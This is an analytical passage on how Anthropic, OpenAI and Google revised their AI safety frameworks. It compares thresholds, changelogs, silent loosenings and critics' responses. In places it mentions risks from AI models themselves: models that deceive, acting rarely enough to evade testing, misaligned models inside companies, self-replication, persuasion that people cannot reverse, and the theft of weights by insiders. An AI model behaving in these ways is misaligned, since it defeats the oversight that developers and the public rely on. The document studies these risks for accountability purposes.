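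Only the last group involves a revision, but the others show why comparing texts isn't enough. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, from which Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. Google's further tests may have been thorough, but if she is right, Google narrowed what its rule required without changing the text, so comparing versions of the framework would not have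 revealed it.

Zhu credits Watchtower with documenting unannounced changes but notes that it defines no measure and reports no check on its own reliability. Watchtower collects cases that campaigners found and thought worth publishing. The group also publicly presses companies when it sees them backtrack, so its cases are not a fair sample of revisions. Estimating how common unannounced changes are requires a systematic count, like Zhu's tracing of 710 commitments from one version to the next.

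The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker also graded companies on whether they had delivered the safety frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul, using five components of the pledge. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reports that the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Most of the gap between that B- and the 34% probably comes from the standards used, since The Midas Project was checking a pledge and the other group was comparing AI companies with nuclear operators.

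### What trackers can see of a revision

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven outside experts judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, and called this "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its worries. That background is a reason for care with the panel's phrase, which implies a motive, but not for doubting its account of the wording, which anyone can check. The panel applied the phrase to all four companies, although Anthropic, for one, had published a long explanation of its change. The panel set its own grades but used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so where the two agree, they are partly relying on the same evidence.

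The table sets each tracker's method against the five tests.

| Tracker | What it judges | Direction | Reasons and disclosure | Timing and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | The current framework | Compared versions for two developers | Notes whether a revision came with an explanation | Publication dates, and the decision-making structure on paper |
| AI Lab Watch | Text and practice, until September 2025 | Close readings of some revisions | Checked test reports against companies' claims | Public dates only |
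| Watchtower | Edits and apparent violations | Case by case | Logs unannounced edits and asks companies to explain | Sets public dates side by side |
| Future of Life Institute | Text, practice and survey answers | The panel's overall judgement | Notes some of the reasons companies gave | Whatever companies choose to report |
| Zhu | Each commitment, from version to version | Codes every change | Codes every material change as announced, partly announced or silent | Not part of the measure |

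The last column is the weakest because trackers can see publication dates but not the internal dates that the timing test needs, and approval is nearly as hard to see. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% on one criterion for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews test results and makes recommendations, yet OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it. The mark is fair for what the document contains, but an outsider can't learn from it whether the group ever objected to anything, let alone to a change in the rules.

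Trackers could close part of this gap by asking companies directly. The Future of Life Institute already sends companies a survey, and five of the nine it graded in 2026 replied. The survey could also ask when each revision was settled and who could have refused it, which trackers can't learn from the text.

### How far to trust the scores

Scoring a framework takes judgement, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a "partial" 25% and a "moderate" 50% is not always sharp. Two of them reviewed every mark for consistency, and the team revised the marks until few disagreements remained. This makes the marks consistent with one another but doesn't show how much a separate team's marks would have differed. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Publishing the reasoning behind each mark addresses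 both concerns well, at least for readers willing to check it.

A harder problem is that the criteria reward numerical thresholds, which make a loosening easier to spot but can still be badly chosen. In August 2025, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models, and a later model scored 49%. Having a number made the first release easy to challenge, but it did not establish that 50% was a sensible limit or that a model scoring 49% was safe.

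Stelling and colleagues say that they check whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good, so a developer could set a threshold too high to catch anything and still score well for having one. For the same reason, a developer that honestly recalibrates by replacing a meaningless exam score with a careful expert assessment improves its policy but may well lose marks on the criterion for quantitative thresholds.

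The scores also measure only what a framework says, not whether the company follows it. Companies outside the five leading developers hold the top mark on 16 of the 65 criteria, and one explanation the researchers offer is that companies can easily make ambitious promises when they are under little pressure to keep them. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share them. A developer will therefore lose marks for deleting a promise it was already breaking, although nothing has changed in practice, but will lose none if it leaves the promise in place and keeps breaking it.

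## Anthropic, October 2024: precise definitions replaced by broader ones

Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy on 15 October 2024, after about thirteen months. None of its models was close to a danger threshold at the time, so the company had little to gain immediately from moving one. Critics nevertheless accused it of replacing fixed thresholds with its own judgement.

### The two texts side by side

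In the 2023 policy, "ASL-3" could mean either a kind of model or the protections such a model needed. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) separated capability thresholds from required safeguards, so that a threshold can require only part of a tier. A model that can help novices build biological weapons needs both the deployment and security safeguards of ASL-3, while one that can automate AI research needs at least the security safeguards, which protect the model's weights. The change was partly a clarification, since Anthropic had explained in a 2023 footnote that it meant the label mainly for the safeguards.

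Other edits changed what the company had to do.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Model able to act and copy itself without help | ASL-3 applies at a "50% aggregate success rate" on a set of tasks | Similar abilities are a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and preparation |
| Showing that a model is below the line | Prespecified evaluations | An "affirmative case" in a Capability Report |
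| Interval between full assessments | Three months | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| Theft of an ASL-3 model's weights by states | States "cannot steal them without significant expense" | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope |
| Releasing an ASL-3 model | Only once "thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe" | Attackers must be "highly unlikely" to get consistent, seriously useful help |
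| Safeguards not ready | "Pause the scaling" or delay deployment | "Act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |

The weapons threshold became more specific. In 2023, a model met it if it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks. The 2024 version describes the person being helped, who has a basic scientific education, funding and up to a year, and compares the model with what was online in 2023. But Anthropic worded this threshold in two ways. In the summary table, the model must help someone "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. The appendix, which has the full definition, is stricter because helping with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one is enough.

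Capability Reports changed how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Staff must now argue in writing that the model is far enough below each one. They map out who might misuse the model and how, test versions without the safety training that could hide its abilities, try to match the best performance a realistic attacker could get from it, and forecast how much additional training might improve its abilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the argument succeeds. If they decide to deploy the model, they first share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

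If the argument fails, Anthropic must treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. This is stricter than waiting for a model to pass a particular test, because doubt alone can trigger ASL-3. But two executives judge whether enough doubt remains, and outsiders have no published pass mark they could use to dispute that judgment.

The new interval depends partly on effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic improvements. Anthropic should "ideally" finish an assessment within about a month of the trigger, so roughly seven months can pass between one assessment and the end of the next. The company also dropped a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. The buffer was larger than the fourfold increase in compute between tests, so it would have stopped a model from passing both the warning mark and the threshold before the next test. Anthropic now makes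 informal forecasts instead.

### Anthropic's reasons and its admitted lapses

*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports the results of Anthropic's first review of its own compliance. The company had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its placeholder tests. In some tests, its staff had also skipped standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, that might have produced "slightly better" results.

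Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, because its tests still showed its models "sufficiently far from the thresholds". It concluded from the lapses that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better.

In a public discussion soon afterwards, Evan Hubinger, who worked on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and had helped with the revision, acknowledged that the company had significantly underestimated what its models could do. But he said the models were so far from the thresholds that better testing would not have shown them crossing. That supports Anthropic's conclusion about risk, though the word "slightly" understated the problem.

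Anthropic explained the larger changes in an eleven-item changelog. It said that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. It had adopted the original autonomy threshold as a stopgap, to have "some threshold" while it worked out the threats. Anthropic now believed that the abilities described in that threshold did not call for ASL-3, and it added a separate threshold for automated AI research. The changelog did not set out the evidence for this belief, so a reader could not tell whether the company had learned something about the danger or had simply reconsidered.

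The lapses do not justify all the changes Anthropic based on them. Missing a deadline by three days is a reason to plan better, or perhaps to allow a longer interval. It has no bearing on whether to keep a safety buffer, which the company dropped for a separate reason.

### SaferAI's lower rating

SaferAI responded by cutting Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 on its five-point scale. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that the company had replaced precise definitions of both its thresholds and its safeguards with qualitative descriptions, and was in effect asking the public to trust it. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology and the company's practice matured. He warned that without numerical benchmarks, Anthropic would find it easier to shift the goalposts as its models improved.

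His main example was the 50% success rate in the autonomy threshold, which he contrasted with the new threshold for automated research. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Anthropic had turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint and added the research threshold alongside it, rather than rewording one into the other. The research threshold also included a number. The weapons threshold had no numerical cutoff in either version.

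Papadatos's argument about accountability was stronger. A written argument may be better evidence about the model than a test score, but the company that writes it also decides whether it is convincing.

Stein-Perlman, the AI Lab Watch founder, took a more mixed view. He thought it reasonable to promise an argument for safety later, since nobody could work out the right safeguards so far in advance. But this made the procedure very important, and it amounted to little more than a decision by two executives, so he wanted strong outside auditing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied that he knew of no third party able to do such an audit. Someone from METR, the evaluation group, answered that its staff were stretched but that companies' reluctance to provide access and information was the bigger obstacle.

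Stein-Perlman also changed his mind about the security rules. At first he thought they were too vague, because Anthropic had removed many specific measures, such as centralised storage for sensitive weights. Another participant pointed out that the new text was more exact about which attackers the company had to keep out and how it should check its defences. Stein-Perlman came to agree that committing to particular measures too early could waste effort, but he still thought a strong version of the broader approach needed outside auditors.

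### A charge that did not fully hold

Stein-Perlman's most serious accusation was that Anthropic had quietly turned a danger threshold into a warning before it revised the policy. He read the 2023 policy as classifying a model as ASL-3 if it succeeded on half of the listed autonomy tasks. But in its evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, Anthropic had called the 50% mark a "yellow line", meaning an early warning set below the real threshold. He rejected Anthropic's explanation that the policy had been ambiguous.

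Hubinger replied that the difference was in terminology. Inside Anthropic, a yellow line was the score above which staff could no longer rule out the dangerous capability, so the stricter safeguards should start there. Stein-Perlman did not think this was a reasonable reading of the original policy, which he thought left no room for judgement once a model scored 50%.

Another participant then reread the documents. The main text did define the threshold by success on "the tasks listed" in an appendix, but Anthropic described the five tasks there as examples and placeholders that it expected to change substantially. The threshold therefore applied to a broader class of tasks, each taking a human expert about two to eight hours. The yellow line in the Claude 3 Opus report referred only to the five examples. On this reading, Anthropic had never relabelled the threshold itself and had not clearly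 changed its policy.

Stein-Perlman accepted the point, apologised, and later said he believed he had corrected the claim everywhere he had made it in public. He had acknowledged from the start that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The correction cleared Anthropic of quietly changing its threshold, but the same participant still thought that the company had either chosen a poor warning test or decided that the five tasks were too easy to represent the whole class, in which case it should have said so in its report. The episode also suggests that the threshold in version 1.0 was not precise, because Anthropic had fixed the pass mark at 50% but could replace the test.

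A second critic, who had accused Anthropic of abandoning evaluations fixed in advance, similarly conceded that the old policy had never fully specified them either. The critic still maintained that the 2023 rule was at least meant to have a trigger that depended on test results, and that part of the complaint is consistent with both texts.

### What changed, and what Anthropic announced

Zhu traced 73 commitments from version 1.0 and found that only 16 reached version 2.0 without a material change. Of the revision's 79 material changes, 47 loosened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the policy, 10 tightened one, and 22 added new commitments. The commitments Anthropic dropped included one to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

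The changelog identified 35 of the 79 changes clearly and 32 only in general terms, and left out 12. If vague mentions count as silent, 21 of the 47 loosenings were silent (45%), against 6 of the 10 tightenings (60%). Of the eight revisions Zhu could compare this way, this was the only one in which tightenings were silent more often. The result is fragile because there were only ten tightenings, and clearly announcing two more of them would have reversed it. Still, it does not suggest that Anthropic advertised its new restrictions and hid the relaxations. For example, Anthropic openly described its safeguard requirements as "less prescriptive".

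The most important change Zhu codes as silent is the one to the pause commitment. Zhu compares the 2023 promise to pause with the 2024 promise to reduce interim risk, under which the two executives may approve faster or simpler substitutes for the ASL-3 safeguards. The 2024 commitment is looser, but by less than the two quotations suggest. Anthropic required the substitutes to give "the same level of assurance". If they could not, it would withdraw a deployed model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. When Anthropic announced the revision, it presented its core commitment as unchanged, which was roughly true of training but less true of deployment.

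A footnote adds an exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

### The scoring sheet for version 2.0

Five of the changes show how differently parts of one revision can score.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Approval | Reasons | Disclosure |
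|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint | Fail | Fail | Partial | Partial | Pass |
| Capability Reports replace prespecified tests | Fail | Partial | Partial | Partial | Pass |
| Assessment interval lengthens | Fail | Fail | Partial | Partial | Pass |
| State attackers who target Anthropic leave the ASL-3 security standard | Fail | Fail | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Interim measures can replace a pause | Fail | Fail | Partial | Fail | Fail |

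The approval marks are partial because the Trust has no veto over changes. Anthropic also showed its assessment method to the British and American AI Safety Institutes, but said that neither had endorsed it. The security change earns a partial mark for disclosure because the company wrote that it had "clarified" which attackers were in scope, without saying it had narrowed the standard for state attackers.

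Every change fails the timing test, because Anthropic had already tested its existing models and applied the new text to them. This matters little for the two thresholds. Those models would have stayed under ASL-2 safeguards under either version, so the results gave Anthropic no immediate reason to change either threshold, and recalibration is the likelier explanation. However, a developer can also loosen a rule because it expects the rule to constrain it soon. In 2023 Anthropic had predicted that the ASL-3 requirements might become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and it activated ASL-3 safeguards seven months after this revision.

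The change to the assessment interval differs from the others because the old rule had already constrained Anthropic. The company missed a deadline and then replaced it with a longer one. The breach was trivial, the company disclosed it, and its complaint about rushed tests is plausible. But outsiders need evidence for this change more than for any other, and Anthropic offered only its own claim that the old interval made the tests worse.

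## OpenAI, April 2025: a rewritten framework on the eve of a major release

OpenAI replaced its framework on 15 April 2025, sixteen months after publishing the first version. The next day it released o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering. The new text is clearer than the old one, but in most places it requires less of the company.

### From "medium or below" to "sufficiently minimize"

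Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It rated each model both with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or below.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the High and Critical capability levels, which describe what a model can do before any safeguards. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

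Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would previously not have released a model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones. Their account overstates the practical difference. The old limit applied to a model's risk rating after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if it lowered that rating, for instance by giving access only to trusted users. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the new wording a large retreat in OpenAI's commitments, but not a functional change.

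OpenAI had a good reason to drop the second rating. It had planned to produce that rating by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now called "flawed". A model that refuses dangerous questions will do badly on such a test, yet a determined user may get past the refusals by rewording the questions. OpenAI now lists the ways a harm could come about, chooses safeguards against each, and records in a Safeguards Report how well they work. Stein-Perlman agreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the old method was inadequate.

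The reason for dropping the lower levels is weaker. According to the changelog, low and medium "were not operationally involved" in OpenAI's work. Perhaps the company meant that it took no action when a model reached medium. But medium was the highest level at which OpenAI could release a model. OpenAI (2025) had restated that rule in February in an update on its voluntary commitments.

The beta also defined "medium". In biology, a medium model could help existing experts make a known weapon, so an outsider could ask whether a safeguarded model still fit that description. "Sufficiently minimize" sets no standard an outsider could check, and Stein-Perlman complained that the phrase could fit any level of danger.

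### High and Critical redefined

The table summarises the definitions. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Threshold | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | An expert could devise a new threat, or someone with basic training could make a weapon | A novice with a basic technical background gets meaningful help towards a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021 |
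| Biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert could devise a highly dangerous new threat, anyone at all could make a known one, or the model could run the whole process | An expert could devise a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could run the whole process |
| Cyberattacks, High | The model develops high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets |
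| Cyberattacks, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, or devises and executes new kinds of attack | The same, but in "many" hardened critical systems instead of all software |
| AI research, High | The model completes open-ended research tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 |
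| AI research, Critical | The model does AI research fully autonomously | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had strengthened the biology thresholds. The fixed 2021 baseline supports him, because without it each new generation of freely available AI would make the next generation's help look smaller. But OpenAI also removed two triggers. A model that lets an expert devise a weak new threat no longer counts as High for that reason, although the beta had treated this as an early sign of catastrophic threats. A model that lets anyone make a known weapon no longer counts as Critical.

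The Critical threshold for cyberattacks became easier to reach, which tightened the policy. Stein-Perlman still found the threshold extremely high. He also worried that models could greatly strengthen human attackers before automating anything, and so before reaching the High threshold.

OpenAI loosened the Critical threshold for AI research the most. In its example, an advance like the one from o1 to o3 would take four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. If that speed had to last three months before OpenAI declared the threshold reached, its models would have advanced about three generations by then. Mowshowitz considered this far too late. OpenAI calls the speedup a lagging indicator and expects a superhuman AI researcher to give earlier warning, but that is also a higher bar than the autonomous researcher in the beta framework.

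Under the beta, a model was also Critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, or survive and replicate unaided. OpenAI moved replication into a new set of "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds, because it considered its threat models for this danger immature. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because outsiders cannot fully study them without classified information. OpenAI explained why it had separated AI research from the other autonomy risks, but not why it had raised the Critical threshold.

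### Persuasion leaves the framework

In the beta, a model reached High in persuasion if it could match a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI used persuasion for the beta's first worked example of holding back a release.

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems it poses needed society-wide solutions. The company would instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations.

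OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. Severity alone can't explain the removal, because the beta had a similar definition of catastrophe and still included persuasion. The requirement that a harm be immediate or irremediable is new, and Mowshowitz thought it was the only technical ground for the exclusion. He objected that people might be unable to reverse mass persuasion, because the model would have persuaded them not to.

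A safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change, telling Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that terms of service are a reasonable way to handle it. Stein-Perlman also agreed with the removal, though he remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the removal a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned more generally against companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approach it.

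### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable protection. The company announced this clause openly in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), along with four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk.
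- It must judge that its own adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The framework adds that it must share information to support this claim.

The clause assumes that safeguards achieve less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If novices can already use a rival's unfiltered model to work towards a weapon, OpenAI's filters may mostly inconvenience legitimate biologists. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote six months earlier, and Google DeepMind adopted a related provision that September.

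Critics thought the rewritten framework would encourage lower standards across the industry. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were fixed.

The conditions keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but they still allow standards to fall step by step. Suppose five developers relax their safeguards in turn, each adding 10% to the existing risk and considering that increase too small to be meaningful. Each passes the test, but together they raise the risk by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). OpenAI could prevent this by measuring every adjustment against the original level of risk, but the framework does not specify a baseline.

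Mowshowitz partly defended the clause, arguing that a developer that has to admit lowering its safeguards also draws attention to the rival that acted recklessly. But two developers could each claim that the other was reckless, so he wanted OpenAI to name the rival and wanted a trusted third party to compare their safeguards. He also warned that the clause would be an easy excuse when the rival's model was much weaker. Stein-Perlman called the clause good, though he did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals. He thought the clause might at least help the company admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

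Rivals can also affect OpenAI's standard without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are enough, it considers the risk from other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it does not attach the four conditions to this step.

### Fine-tuned models and the changelog

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on selected material. An attacker could use it to remove a model's refusals or add specialist skills, so testing a fine-tuned version can reveal abilities that the ordinary model does not show.

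In the beta, OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. In version 2, it matches its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what it would do "if the weights will be released". A separate footnote covers models that OpenAI derives from one below High, by fine-tuning it, compressing it or training a smaller model to imitate it. These ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

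Within a day, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, posted on X about the 2023 promise and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still happy overall to see an updated framework, which he noted was not strictly required. Mowshowitz also warned readers that the changelog was incomplete.

One of its twelve items covers how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities. But OpenAI described that change as giving "more detail" and considering a range of techniques, which would lead a reader to expect more testing. No item mentions the footnote, which Zhu uses as a prime example of a silent weakening.

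Goldman and Kahn do not report any reply from OpenAI to Adler. The new text does suggest a defence, which is that attackers who cannot fine-tune a model cannot use abilities that only fine-tuning brings out. OpenAI also says that letting users fine-tune a model can require a new assessment. But anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model freely.

According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had ignored its promise to test fine-tuned versions. He said it had also ignored the beta's commitment to independent audits, which OpenAI replaced with outside evaluation when it thinks a deployment warrants it. He called the new audit wording weaker but more honest. If he is right, the deletions changed little in practice, but the tests and audits may still have been needed.

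### An unfinished response to Critical models

Stein-Perlman found the new framework better organised than the old one. He welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. But only cyber capabilities clearly trigger safeguards against such models, and OpenAI would accept good behaviour in tests as evidence that a model is safe. He objected that a model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none appeared during testing.

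He also wrote that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. For now, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As written, this is stricter than the beta, which allowed development to continue once safeguards brought the rating down to high. But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard, and it has set no minimum for what that standard must contain.

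OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it was still rewriting the framework after finding that an upcoming model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### How much OpenAI announced

Zhu traced 41 commitments from the beta and found that nine reached version 2 without a material change. Of the revision's 42 material changes, 30 loosened or removed a commitment, two tightened one, and ten added one. OpenAI clearly announced 18 of the 42, partly announced 14, and did not announce ten. The silent revision rate is 57% (24 of 42) on the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and 24% (10 of 42) on the lenient measure, which does not.

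The strict rate is the lowest for any developer in Zhu's study, though it still covers more than half the changes. OpenAI clearly announced 6 of the 10 additions but only 11 of the 30 loosenings. One unannounced change weakened a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. These counts are approximate, because Zhu's coders disagreed most often about whether an announcement was clear or partial.

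### What OpenAI knew, and the scoring sheet

OpenAI has not published the date it finalized the text. But both versions call for testing before release, and version 2 names o3 as a model it covers, so the company probably had most of its o3 test results by 15 April. It wrote in the new framework that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could.

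Later events fit that account. In June, OpenAI warned that its future models would have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development (Nolan, 2025). It did not rate a model High in cybersecurity until February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The old weapons and cyber thresholds therefore probably would not have delayed o3, although OpenAI had reason to expect that they would soon affect its releases.

The company was also under pressure to test quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes earlier reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said automation had helped the company find "a good balance". OpenAI gave more frequent releases as one reason for the revision, but this explains its greater use of automated tests better than it explains its looser thresholds.

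| Change | Timing | Direction | Approval | Reasons | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficiently minimize" replaces the medium ceiling | Fail | Partial | Unknown | Partial | Partial |
| Critical threshold for AI research rises | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Fail | Partial |
| Persuasion removed | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Partial | Pass |
| Safeguards may fall after a rival's release | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Partial | Pass |
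| Fine-tuned testing tied to expected access | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Fail | Partial |
| Derived models ordinarily need no further safety measures | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Fail | Fail |

The timing marks follow the rule used for Anthropic. OpenAI had already tested its existing models and applied the new text to their later updates. Whether o3's results influenced the wording is unknown.

The beta required anyone proposing a change to submit the new text with evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group would review the proposal, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could overrule that decision. OpenAI has not said whether its board considered version 2. Its announcement and changelog contain no evidence against any of the changes, and version 2 no longer requires such evidence for future revisions.

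Goalpost shifting is hardest to rule out for persuasion. OpenAI stopped assessing models for persuasion risk before releasing them, so outsiders cannot tell whether o3 would have crossed the old threshold. The company could largely settle this by publishing any persuasion results it had for o3 in April 2025.

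## Anthropic, May 2025: a security requirement narrowed before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, a month after OpenAI's rewrite, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to narrow the group of dishonest employees it must be able to stop from stealing an ASL-3 model's weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

### The sequence

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
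| 19 September 2023 | In version 1.0, Anthropic promises to define ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3 |
| After the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 | Anthropic decides to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model |
| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 adds higher thresholds and drops a promise about ASL-4 evaluations |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 narrows the ASL-3 security standard |
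| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, and the journalist Garrison Lovely accuses it of abandoning the 2023 promise |
| 23 May 2025 | The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticises the security change |

Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 before it had evidence that Opus 4 might need it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2 to suffice, but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold, and it wanted to practise running the stricter safeguards before they became necessary.

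Anthropic then tested Opus 4 repeatedly during training. Its *System Card* (2025) reports stronger results on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers said the model behaved in a qualitatively different way from any they had tried. One internal team wrote up the findings, a second team criticised them, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic has not published the date of that decision, but it probably had much of the evidence by 14 May, because it had to finish all these steps by 22 May.

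### The employees the standard no longer covers

In version 2.1, Anthropic committed to "mitigate most insider risk", except from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. In version 2.2, Anthropic commits to mitigating only "basic insider risk" and excludes both sophisticated and state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request it for a limited time, while a basic insider has no access. An employee who has never worked with the weights can therefore fall outside the standard because they are allowed to request access to those systems.

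The change mainly concerns employees with access who steal the weights for money, out of a grievance or on behalf of a criminal group. It made little difference for state-compromised insiders, because the main text of version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic by compromising its staff.

Such a person would bypass Anthropic's filters, as would anyone who stole the weights. They could also sell the model or post it online, and nobody could recall the copies that others had downloaded.

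Anthropic did build obstacles to this. Any employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could send them out in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but would need about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to reach sufficiently low rates only over time.

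These controls also hinder employees with access, so Anthropic did not leave the weights open to them, but it no longer had to show that the controls were good enough against those employees. Its non-binding plans from October 2024 had been to replace standing high-level access to the weights with temporary access. Completing that plan would not bring anyone back within the standard, because people who can request temporary access count as sophisticated under the new definition.

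### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt, who works at the non-profit Redwood Research, wrote that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. He thought the reduction might be large but said he could not tell. Anthropic had not said what share of its employees could get access, or what counts as a system that processes weights. He guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which could include a large share of the technical staff.

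The number matters partly because hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. Suppose each account with access has a 1% chance of being hijacked in a year, independently of the others. The chance that hackers hijack at least one is about 18% with 20 accounts (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 98% with 400. The standard still requires Anthropic to withstand organised criminals, including those who use a stolen account. Greenblatt doubted that the company could do that if it could not also stop the account's owner. The physical key helps, because the owner has it and a distant hacker usually does not, but a hacker who controls the owner's laptop may be able to wait until the owner has used the key.

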